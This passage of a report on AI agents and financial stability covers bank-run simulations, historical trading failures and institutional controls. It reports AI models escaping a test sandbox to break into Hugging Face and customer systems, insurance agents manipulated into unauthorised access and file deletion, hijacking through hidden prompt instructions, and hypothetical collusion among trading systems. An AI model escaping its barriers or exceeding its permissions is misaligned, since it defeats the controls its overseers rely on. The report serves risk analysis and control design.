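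If a bank's trading system did learn to collude with others, the bank would have lost control, because the system's target would be profit, while the bank's objective would presumably be profit earned in competition. Staff would find no suspicious messages or forbidden orders, and the desk's results would look good, so nobody would have much reason to investigate. The learning fault is a different problem, because the system has not learned to meet its target and is passing up profit. Staff could detect this by making the system place larger orders for a while and seeing whether it earned more. In a market where the other systems retaliate, the same test would lose money and make holding back look like the right choice.

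### Fifteen depositors and a bank

A bank run has the opposite cause, with everyone acting too soon instead of holding back. A bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods, so it can't repay everyone at once without selling assets at low prices. If enough depositors expect others to withdraw their money, it makes sense to withdraw too, and a sound bank can fail.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) introduces FRAIL, a test of how groups of language-model agents behave. In its bank-run game, 15 agents each have a deposit of 1 and decide in each of twelve rounds whether to withdraw it. Withdrawing pays 1, and staying to the end pays 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank starts with 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which return 1.131 per unit if held to the end but 0.85 if sold early.

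The bank can cover eight withdrawals. A ninth forces it to sell so much at the low price that its remaining assets are worth less than what it has promised. If it fails then, the six remaining depositors get about 0.82 each. An agent making a single, final choice should therefore stay only if it thinks the bank has at least a 61% chance of surviving. Each agent sees its own deposit and the bank's overall position a round late, and can't communicate with the others.

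FRAIL has two more games. In debt rollover, as their loans fall due, eight lenders decide whether to take repayment or extend them, and the borrower's assets don't start to pay out until round four. In crowdfunding, 15 backers decide whether to pledge to a project that needs 14 of them, and they get their money back if it doesn't launch.

Fu and colleagues ran each game five times with each of seven models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax-M3. All agents in a game used the same model. The bank failed in 77% of games and the borrower in 83%, while 23% of the crowdfunding projects never launched. Of the 29 borrowers that failed, 26 did so before their first assets paid out.

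No model was consistently safe. DeepSeek's depositors kept the bank alive in all five games, but its lenders brought down the borrower in all five. Claude's depositors always ruined the bank, while its lenders did better than any other model's, saving three of five borrowers. A bank that tested a model only as a depositor or only as a lender could easily misjudge it.

### What the failure rates leave out

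These failure rates are high, but the researchers deliberately set the games near the point where the bank could either survive or fail. When they gave the bank more cash and better assets and tested four of the models again, it still survived only three of 20 games. The bank also had no deposit insurance and no central bank to lend to it. Because no people played, the results can't show that AI depositors panic more than human ones.

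The way agents state their choices probably also contributes to the failures. Each agent reports a probability of withdrawing, and a random draw then determines whether it does. If all 15 agents reported just 10% in every round, about 11 would withdraw within twelve rounds, more than the bank can survive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the average reported probability rose towards 53%, and by then the agents clearly expected trouble. Fu and colleagues list a version in which agents choose directly as a further check.

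They also tried three remedies. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder could pay agents for a binding promise to stay. In the second, it could ask for unpaid promises, which agents could leave after giving notice. In the third, the agents could form a coalition of their own, whose members saw how much the others had committed. The table gives the share of games that failed:

| Game | No remedy | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalition |
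|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Payment worked worst for the bank and the borrower because the money they promised added to their debts, so they made few offers and the total committed stayed small. Early commitments mattered most. When agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of games succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Coalitions did little to help the two GPT models, which lost nine of their ten bank-run games even when a coalition was available.

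The remedies also gave agents information they otherwise lacked, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of knowing what others have promised from the effect of being bound by a promise. If the information accounts for most of the effect, a bank might make AI depositors less likely to withdraw just by publishing reliable figures more often. If the binding promise matters more, the bank would need something like a fixed-term deposit.

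### Traders that don't follow the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve system, found much less to worry about. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, they repeated Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino's experiment on herding, replacing the 32 finance professionals in London with language models.

The traders act one at a time, buying or selling an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal suggests the asset is worth 100, and a blue one suggests 0. Hansen and Lee define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own signal to follow the majority.

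In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so herding is never profitable. If earlier buying has raised the price to 70, a trader who sees a blue signal should value the asset at 50 and sell. The models followed their signals in 61% of decisions, and the professionals in 46%. When the models ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

In the second version, the market maker suspects that most trades are random, so the price adjusts too slowly. The traders know that nearly all trades come from informed people. After two purchases, the price has risen only to about 58, but a trader who sees blue should still value the asset at about 69 and therefore buy, even though a blue signal alone would be a reason to sell. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals, and never herded.

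This is good evidence that those models didn't follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee cite a similar result from Henning and colleagues, in which language-model traders kept prices close to an asset's fundamental value, which should make bubbles less likely.

However, part of the models' restraint came from a mistake. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they estimated the asset's value from their own signal and ignored what the earlier trades implied. In the second version, herding would have been the better choice in over a third of decisions. Once the researchers told them when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would presumably correct an error that cost it three-quarters of its profit, and its models would then herd more.

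Something as trivial as a colour could also mislead the models. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, a quarter of all decisions were wrong, including every decision by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. All four models in the study, which also included Llama 3 and Nova Pro, are now old, so the exact percentages don't describe the systems firms would use today.

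The Federal Reserve results are compatible with FRAIL's. In the trading experiment, other traders' decisions can inform a trader but can't change what the asset is worth, so an agent that works out its own payoff would ignore the crowd. In a bank run, other people's withdrawals reduce what is left for those who stay, so the same agent might well join them.

Evidence from markets made up entirely of AI traders is less reassuring. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that these traders show many human biases and act on their expectations more directly than people do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a bubble will form when they trade together. *Dissecting AI Trading* suggests that regulators could steady these markets through the traders' instructions. That may be possible, but Hansen and Lee's experiment shows that added instructions can also start herding.

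### When everyone uses the same model

Hansen and Lee gave each trader its own signal, so the traders had different information. Real firms that use the same model and the same news could reach the same conclusion without watching one another. Lee's later paper with Nagaraj, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), shows mathematically that when many agents share a model, adding more agents can't reduce the part of the risk that comes from the model.

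Suppose 1,000 firms each use an AI agent that makes a serious error on one day in a hundred. If the errors are independent, about ten firms go wrong on a typical day, and more than 25 almost never do. If the errors come from a model they all share, all 1,000 firms go wrong on the same one day in a hundred, and none do on the other 99. A firm that examined only its own agent couldn't distinguish the two cases, because its own record would look the same in both. Nagaraj and Lee's figures are illustrative and don't show how much of the error is shared in practice.

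FRAIL can't settle that either, because it never mixed models in one game. The Bank of England told Parliament in April 2026 that it was running simulations of AI risks, with testing to focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June it joined the Bundesbank and the BIS's innovation arm in a larger effort, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), which is meant to let central banks watch language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The project was only starting when the BIS announced it, and the announcement gave no results. Comparing markets that have one model with markets that have several would be especially useful, because it would help show whether variety among models makes herding less likely.

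### Deposits that leave within the hour

In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned about AI and deposit runs. Runs can be fast even without AI. Fu and colleagues note that customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023. But software that watches a bank's condition and can move money by itself would remove the remaining delays, such as those that occur when customers are asleep or haven't seen the news.

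If a bank has £1 billion in cash and its customers try to withdraw £4 billion evenly over ten days, the cash lasts two and a half days, which may be long enough to arrange a loan from the central bank. If the customers' AI agents try to withdraw the same amount evenly over an hour, the cash lasts 15 minutes.

For this reason, a bank run by AI agents withdrawing deposits is mostly ordinary instability at higher speed. Each agent protects its owner's money, as its owner would want, and the bank never controlled its depositors. This is true of the FRAIL agents, since nothing suggests that they were pursuing a hidden goal or exceeding their authority. Control would be lost if agents withdrew deposits because a model they shared had misread the bank's accounts, or if an agent made transfers that its company had authorised it only to recommend.

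A company can, on its own, correct an agent that misreads accounts or exceeds its authority, but it can't prevent a run by telling a well-behaved agent to wait. If other depositors' agents don't wait too, the company will be among the last to withdraw its money.

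## What market incidents show about loss of control

Most of the evidence so far on rule-breaking, collusion and runs comes from simulations. Real incidents are messier, but they test real controls, and investigators have reconstructed some of them from order logs and internal emails, occasionally to the second. The same questions apply to each incident. What had the institution delegated, and could its staff work out why the system acted as it did? Did the system pursue a bad target, or fail to carry out a sound instruction? Did it exceed its approved limits, and how long did people take to stop it?

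### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% or 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together. Their staff published preliminary findings within two weeks and full findings on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains both.

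The staff traced the fall to one large sale at a time when traders were already worried about European debt. An investor, which the press soon identified as the fund manager Waddell & Reed, decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further losses. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index. The investor chose to sell them through a program rather than through a broker or by hand. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

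Trading volume is usually a fair guide to how much a market can absorb, but high-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a position for only seconds, made it misleading that afternoon. They bought many of the first contracts and then resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the investor's program sent more sell orders as trading volume rose.

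Suppose traders exchange 50,000 contracts in one minute. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume then sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by passing contracts back and forth, the program sells 9,000, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep them.

The investor's program started at 2:32 p.m. and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. The Chicago exchange's circuit breaker, an automatic rule that pauses trading when prices move too sharply, then halted the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price started to rise. The program kept running and sold the remaining contracts by about 2:51. Many individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, some to a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

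The same investor had made a similar sale within the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts then took more than five hours, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

Several parties disputed the official account. CME Group, which owns the exchange, replied that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the program sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The second claim fits the regulators' figures, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when trading paused. Nanex, a data firm that studied the investor's trades, argued that the program had mostly posted offers for buyers to accept, and that high-frequency traders caused the damage by selling aggressively.

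In a 2017 *Journal of Finance* study using records of individual accounts, Andrei Kirilenko and three co-authors found that high-frequency traders behaved during the Flash Crash of May 2010 much as they had on the three previous days. On this evidence, those traders didn't start the crash, though their normal behaviour probably made it worse.

In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the next year. The authorities alleged that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on 6 May 2010, but the 2010 findings hadn't mentioned him. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later examined the order data and thought it very unlikely that his orders had caused the crash.

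These disputes are about how much of the fall the program caused, and they may never be settled. There is much less doubt about how the investor set the program. It was a fixed rule that anyone could have read, and it did what the investor asked. The investor presumably wanted to reduce its risk at a reasonable price, but the instruction left out the price. This is about the simplest form of a badly chosen target. The sale broke no law, and a good part of the harm fell on other people, so the investor's own results would have been a poor warning of that harm.

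### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the causes in unusual detail.

Knight used a program called SMARS to route orders. It took a customer's order, known as the parent, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg.

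In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

On the first morning of the programme, customers' orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders without tracking how much it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but SMARS never received that information. From 212 small orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing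 another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them when they arrived. The SEC called them a missed opportunity to fix the problem before the market opened at 9:30.

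Knight also had a limit that could have stopped the losses, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The limit was $2 million, and it applied to the holding account that received the unwanted positions. Those positions eventually totalled $6.65 billion. At an even pace, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in less than a second. Knight's final loss was about 7% of the positions. A 7% loss on $2 million would have been $140,000, and the loss with a working limit would probably have been even lower, because Knight's own orders caused part of the price moves. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

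Senior staff saw positions building up in the account soon after the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly find out where the new ones were coming from. They tried to repair the system while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to start running on those servers too.

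An engineer with a few hours could have read the SMARS code and explained every order it sent, but Knight's staff had only minutes, and they guessed wrong about the cause. An institution can therefore lose control of a system whose code is fully readable if the system does damage faster than people can diagnose it. Waiting for a diagnosis before stopping the system would be an even worse plan with an AI whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct in hindsight.

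One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns that stopped certain strategies from trading when losses passed a limit. A control that stops one system or firm from acting is often called a kill switch. Knight hadn't put one on its router, although the SEC's rule on controls for firms with direct market access was already in force. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and in 2013 its parent company merged with a rival.

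Knight's objective was sound, but its system failed to carry out the instruction to fill 212 customer orders. Nothing in the case suggests that the software had acquired an aim of its own.

### Citigroup's basket

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created an order worth $444 billion. In 2024, the UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank's trading arm a total of £61.6 million over the incident.

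Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm set to sell it over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of European shares, about 24 times what he had intended to sell. Several share indices dropped for a few minutes, and the bank lost about $48 million.

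The order had a human in the loop. A pop-up window showed the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and he was able to dismiss them all without reading them. Like Knight with its 97 emails, Citigroup had the information it needed in a form that was easy to ignore. It also had no hard limit that would have rejected the whole basket.

The algorithm worked properly throughout, and its slow pace limited the loss. When the trader cancelled, it had sold less than 1% of what it had been given to sell. A program that didn't take time into account, like the one in the Flash Crash, might have sold far more. Slow execution therefore gives people a chance to catch an absurd instruction that the system cannot detect.

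### A fund run by a computer

The Flash Crash program, SMARS and Citigroup's algorithm all followed fixed rules. Cases that involve statistical forecasts are closer to AI, but there is much less public information about them.

In 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, agreed to let K1, a system offered by the Monaco investment firm Tyndaris, trade for him. K1 estimated investors' mood from news and social media, forecast the direction of US stock futures, and sent orders to a broker. Bloomberg reported that it was to manage $2.5 billion, of which $250 million was Li's own cash and the rest was borrowed.

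K1 began trading at the end of 2017. By February 2018 it was regularly losing money, including more than $20 million in one day. Li's company claimed about $23 million from Tyndaris, alleging that it had exaggerated what K1 could do. Tyndaris denied this and claimed about $3 million in unpaid fees. The two sides settled before the trial in London, so no court ruled on either claim.

Li's dispute with Tyndaris was about how a person had described the K1 system to a client, and neither side needed to show that K1 had any objective other than profit. Two months of losses seldom show whether a forecasting system is bad or good but unlucky. The worst day involved a stop-loss order, which sells a position once its loss reaches a set level. Li's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as Tyndaris had promised wouldn't have triggered it. But a stop-loss is a control that makes a loss permanent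 even if the price later recovers.

K1 was opaque to Li in that he couldn't check whether it worked as Tyndaris had described. A judgment might have shown how much Tyndaris's own staff could explain, but the parties settled first.

### Zillow's homes

Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 to resell them for a small profit. It based its offers on an algorithm's estimate of what each home would be worth. In November 2021 the company announced that it was leaving the business and cutting about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying division lost about $881 million that year.

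Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. House prices had risen very quickly in early 2021 and then slowed, which made forecasting hard for a model trained on the rise. Zillow also faced a selection problem, like a bank that picks the positions with the lowest estimated risk, because homeowners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose the estimates are right on average, with errors whose standard deviation is 5% of a home's value, and owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that. Zillow then overpays by about 4% on the homes it buys, or $14,000 on a $350,000 house. Real owners know less about their homes' value, and Zillow could allow for the effect by offering less, but a company in a hurry to buy homes may not want to.

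In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032. The *Wall Street Journal* and others reported that managers feared missing their purchase targets, raised offers above what the algorithm suggested, and made it harder for pricing staff to lower those offers. Shareholders made similar allegations in a lawsuit. If the reports are right, the number of homes bought had become the target, and it was a poor proxy for the objective of buying homes that would sell at a profit. People set that target and pursued it partly by overruling the algorithm.

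The popular account that Zillow lost control to an algorithm is therefore at best half right. Opendoor, a competitor that also relied on algorithms to price homes, kept buying. Better management of the same kind of model might well have limited the damage at Zillow.

### Two Sigma's altered models

Two Sigma, a large American hedge fund manager, trades on forecasts from statistical models. In January 2025 the SEC found that Two Sigma employees had known since at least March 2019 about weaknesses that let staff change the settings of live models without approval. The firm didn't fix them until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher altered more than a dozen models, which led the firm to make investments it wouldn't otherwise have made.

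US authorities later charged the researcher, Jian Wu, with fraud. They alleged that he had changed settings that limited how far a new model could copy the forecasts of existing ones. His models then looked more successful than they were, and his pay rose with their apparent success. Some clients' accounts did more than $400 million better than they otherwise would have, while others did about $165 million worse. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the clients who had lost out, and its two advisory businesses paid $90 million in penalties.

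Of the older cases, this one comes closest to an unnoticed change in a trading system's objective. The models kept running, and nobody outside could see that their objective had changed slightly. However, the alleged cause was an employee with a financial motive and access to the settings. An AI agent that had permission to edit the same settings, and was scored on the models' apparent success, might make the same changes without a financial motive. This is only an analogy, but in both cases the firm would have failed to check changes to the settings before they took effect.

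### The incidents of 2026

According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* of November 2026, recent incidents had demonstrated that the risk of misalignment would increase as AI agents, alone or in groups, took on more complex tasks with little human involvement. The committee did not say that agents had already gone wrong inside British financial firms. It called for strong access controls, monitoring, and rigorous testing by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

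Neither the record's discussion of AI agents nor the summary of the Bank of England's Financial Stability Report names the incidents. The most likely candidate is one that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models, while OpenAI was evaluating them, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share AI models. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (ThaiCERT, 2026) adds that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental one. They got past the barriers around a cybersecurity test, reached the public internet, and also entered customers' environments on other AI infrastructure services. OpenAI found that the incident had affected more outside organisations than it first reported.

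The Bank certainly knew about this incident, because its governor, Andrew Bailey, responded to a newspaper article about it that had called the Bank's own defences primitive. He rejected the criticism but agreed that the author was right to draw attention to how serious the issue was (Investment International, *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*). At the end of August he told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The FPC may also have had other incidents in mind, since it referred to groups of agents as well as single ones.

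The OpenAI incident happened at an AI developer, and none of these reports names a financial institution among those affected. The FPC's record also mentions recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft, which disrupted many firms at once, as examples of dependence on a few suppliers. It discusses the risk of misaligned agents separately.

A bank should still take the incident seriously. The models reached Hugging Face without direction from an outside attacker, and they got past limits that their developer had enforced with software, which is normally a much firmer control than a written instruction. A bank that puts an agent behind a software barrier assumes the agent can't get around it, and that assumption becomes less safe as agents get better at hacking. However, the models were taking a test that called for hacking skills, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent that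 reconciles accounts or drafts research would try to break out.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the attack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

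By far the largest loss among these incidents therefore involved an AI system at a financial institution, and the system ended up serving a purpose the institution opposed. Its objective does not appear to have drifted, though. As far as anyone has shown, Binance's tool would have kept doing its job if the attackers had not taken it over. A system that was given a bad target, or learned the wrong one, fails during ordinary work and will fail again even after the firm changes every password. Here the attackers had their own objective and took over a system that could help them reach it, much as they might have taken over an employee's laptop.

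The remedies differ for the same reason. Binance would have to change the target or the training to correct a drifting objective. To protect against a hijack, it needs to restrict who can instruct the tool and what the tool can access, because even a perfectly aligned tool could hand over the money if it follows instructions from whoever has logged in.

The distinction is less clear for language models than for a laptop. Attackers can sometimes take over a language model by hiding instructions in a web page or document it reads, because the model doesn't reliably separate the material it is processing from the instructions it should follow. That would involve a weakness in the model as well as a crime by an outsider, but the goal would still come from the attackers. The theft does show that when an institution delegates authority to a system, anyone who takes control of the system gains that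 authority too.

### The older cases compared

The six older incidents can be set side by side:

| Incident | What the institution delegated | Opaque? | What failed | Approved bounds crossed? | Time to stop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Timing and size of futures sales | No | Target: it ignored price and time | No | 13 minutes, by the exchange | No single figure |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Routing of customers' orders | No, but too fast to diagnose | Execution: faulty old code | Yes, a $2 million account limit | 45 minutes | Over $460 million |
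| Tyndaris, 2018 | Forecasts and trades | Yes, to the client | Disputed | No finding | About two months | Over $20 million on the worst day |
| Zillow, 2021 | Estimates of home values | Partly | Forecasts, and managers' push for volume | None known | Several months | $304 million write-down in one quarter |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Execution of a share basket | No | A typing error and weak limits | No, the algorithm followed its order | About 15 minutes | About $48 million |
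| Two Sigma, 2019–2023 | Investment decisions | Partly | Control over model settings | Yes, by an employee | Over four years from the first warning | $165 million repaid |

The well-documented incidents show that firms failed to set limits, had limits that weren't connected to anything that could block an order, or couldn't react as fast as their software. Where the target was wrong, people had chosen it. None of these incidents proves that an AI system pursued ends of its own, so Knight Capital and the Flash Crash don't support claims about rogue AI, though they are good evidence of failures in human control.

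The incidents remain good evidence that a large, regulated, experienced firm can have a limit, a monitoring screen and 97 warnings, and still take 45 minutes to stop a simple program. This matters for AI because firms are probably not much better at stopping a complicated program, at least without controls designed for the purpose.

The table also shows that the three fixed-rule systems failed publicly within an hour, while the problems involving statistical models lasted for months or years. Staff at Two Sigma could have switched a model off, but they didn't know they needed to. Six cases can't establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern, since a faulty forecast loses a little money on each of many decisions while a runaway program loses a lot at once.

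### Why silence is weak evidence

There is still no well-documented public case of an AI agent at a bank, fund or lender pursuing the wrong goal and causing a large loss. A failure on the scale of Knight Capital would be almost impossible to hide, so such failures can't be common. But the absence of public cases is much weaker evidence that smaller or slower failures are rare.

Few firms let AI agents handle important work alone, so there have been few opportunities for serious failures. In her June speech, which the BIS published, Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought that could change quickly. Even if 30 firms had each run an autonomous trading agent for a year without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% per firm each year.

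Failures also have to become public, which requires someone to notice that something went wrong, recognise that the system's goal was the cause, and disclose it, by choice or because they are forced to. Suppose AI agents at financial firms did 20 things last year that seriously conflicted with their firms' intentions. If the firms recognised half of them and one in ten of those became public, each case had a 5% chance of coming to light. The chance that the public heard about none would be about 36%. Nobody knows the true figures, but these aren't extreme.

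Even honest firms might have trouble with the middle step. Business Quarter reports that the FPC expects institutions will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A firm that can't answer those questions will probably record an agent's mistake as a processing error or a bad trade. Firms that do know the cause have reasons to keep quiet. Tyndaris and its client settled, and the public learned about the weakness in Two Sigma's models years after employees first identified it.

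Misalignment can also look like good performance for a while. Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was wrong. Managers see no such signal when an agent meets its profit target by taking risks the firm doesn't measure, and they may give it more money before the first loss.

Firms probably have better evidence in their logs of orders that separate software has blocked. A regulator that collected these logs from many firms could learn more in a year than by waiting for the next public failure.

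## How institutions limit, monitor and stop their systems

Software that blocks forbidden orders is one of several controls a firm can put on an AI agent. Some controls apply before the agent starts work, and others matter only after staff have switched it off. Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle foreign payments for its business customers. The agent would read each instruction, buy the currency and send the money, 10,000 times a day. The bank wants the right amount to reach the right recipient on time, lawfully and at a fair exchange rate, but the agent's target is a low cost per payment.

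The consultation draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes many of the controls that the bank might use. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the draft in June and a final version in October.

### Listing and rating the agent

The bank first enters the agent in its inventory, a list of every AI system it uses. Some large banks record each system's purpose, risk rating, approvals and responsible staff, according to the FSB. For agents, they also list the tools each one can use. A few banks also "certify" an agent for work within set boundaries, so that other departments can reuse it.

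The rating covers both how important the agent is to the bank and how much harm it could do. The two can differ widely. An agent that sorts documents may matter little to the bank's survival but still have access to thousands of customers' records.

An inventory helps staff see and stop a system in time, because they can't switch off an agent they don't know about. It misses AI tools that employees use without permission and agents that vendors add to software the bank already has. Risk ratings also go out of date. If managers move the payments agent from refunds under £100 to larger payments, its low rating from the first month may still determine how closely staff check it.

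A badly chosen target is easiest to correct before the agent is built. For example, an agent that minimises cost per payment might delay payments so that it can buy currency in bulk. A reviewer who asks what the target leaves out could add a penalty for late payments.

### Validating something that keeps changing

Next, staff who didn't build the agent test it. This independent validation is the main defence against an agent that has learned the wrong target. In one FSB case study, a large bank expected a machine-learning model to outperform the conventional model in its trading business. Tests showed that the new model didn't consistently outperform the old one, and that its training data didn't represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

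Testing before approval suits a model that stays the same afterwards, such as a simple credit scorecard. An AI agent's behaviour depends on its language model, instructions, tools and whatever it reads while working. An agent with three versions of its instructions, two of its model and six tools that staff can switch on or off has 384 possible configurations (3 × 2 × 2⁶). Most of them probably behave alike, but validators who have tested one can't be sure which others behave the same way.

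A bank doesn't control every part of an AI payment agent. The Financial Stability Board has warned that vendors may change the underlying model without adequate notice. A small change in the wording of a prompt can also change the output significantly. If validators want to be 95% confident after each update that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than one payment in a thousand, they need to test about 3,000 payments and find no serious errors. At ten minutes of expert review per payment, that takes 500 hours, and the vendor may release another update a month later.

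Testing each step separately is quicker but can mislead. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish a 200-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

A bank can ask the vendor to keep the approved version available, rerun a standard set of tests after every change, and return to the approved version if the results get worse. This fails if the vendor withdraws that version. It can also fail if the agent keeps notes on past work, because restoring the approved version leaves the notes unchanged.

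The industry largely accepts that existing model risk management suits AI agents poorly. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, told the Financial Stability Board that some of these practices may not carry over to agents, partly because vendors don't share their training data or testing methods (GFMA, 2026). It also said that approval before deployment is not enough for systems whose capabilities can change afterwards.

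Testing can still find serious faults. DIGIT's *12 steps to safer AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer tested its agents. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to access systems they weren't authorised to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. The agents did this because they were manipulated, so the case is weak evidence of how often they would do the same in ordinary work.

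### Limits outside the agent's reach

If someone can get an agent to delete files, the simplest remedy is to deny it permission to delete them. Security specialists call this the principle of least privilege. A payments agent, for example, needs to read customers' instructions and request payments, but not to change a recipient's stored bank details. The Financial Stability Board also suggested giving agents no access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each transaction.

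Narrow permissions stop an agent from acting outside its approved bounds. They tend to widen gradually, as staff grant extra access to fix urgent problems and forget to remove it. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be unsafe together. For example, an agent that can both edit the list of approved recipients and pay anyone on it can pay anyone.

To enforce limits on amounts, the bank needs separate software between the agent and the market. If the bank can afford to lose £200,000 before staff react, and the euro could fall 2% against the pound in that time, it should hold at most £10 million in spare euros (£200,000 / 0.02). The software should reject any purchase that would exceed that limit. It also has to count orders that the agent has sent but the market hasn't filled. Otherwise the agent could send five £5 million orders within a second, each apparently within the limit,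 and end up with £25 million.

The FSB suggested human approval for transactions above a certain value. An agent whose payments above £50,000 wait for approval might get a £90,000 payment out faster by splitting it in two, so the bank should also cap the total each recipient can receive in a day. These limits fail if they aren't connected to a system that can block transactions, as Knight Capital's weren't. They also don't stop thousands of small payments that are wrong but within the limits.

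### Logs and drift

The bank monitors the agent by logging which version acted, what data it read, which tools it used and who approved the result. The log should come from the tools, not from the agent's own account of its work, and it is only useful if someone reads it. In an FSB example, an insurer has a language model set out its reasoning, but takes into account research showing that this reasoning may not match the steps the model actually follows.

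Drift monitoring compares the agent's recent work with its work at the time of approval. Once conditions change, it can reveal that the agent learned the wrong target. Suppose other banks normally return 50 of the agent's payments a day, or 0.5%, because the details are wrong. Chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 7, so the bank sets an alarm to go off when the count exceeds 71, three standard deviations above normal.

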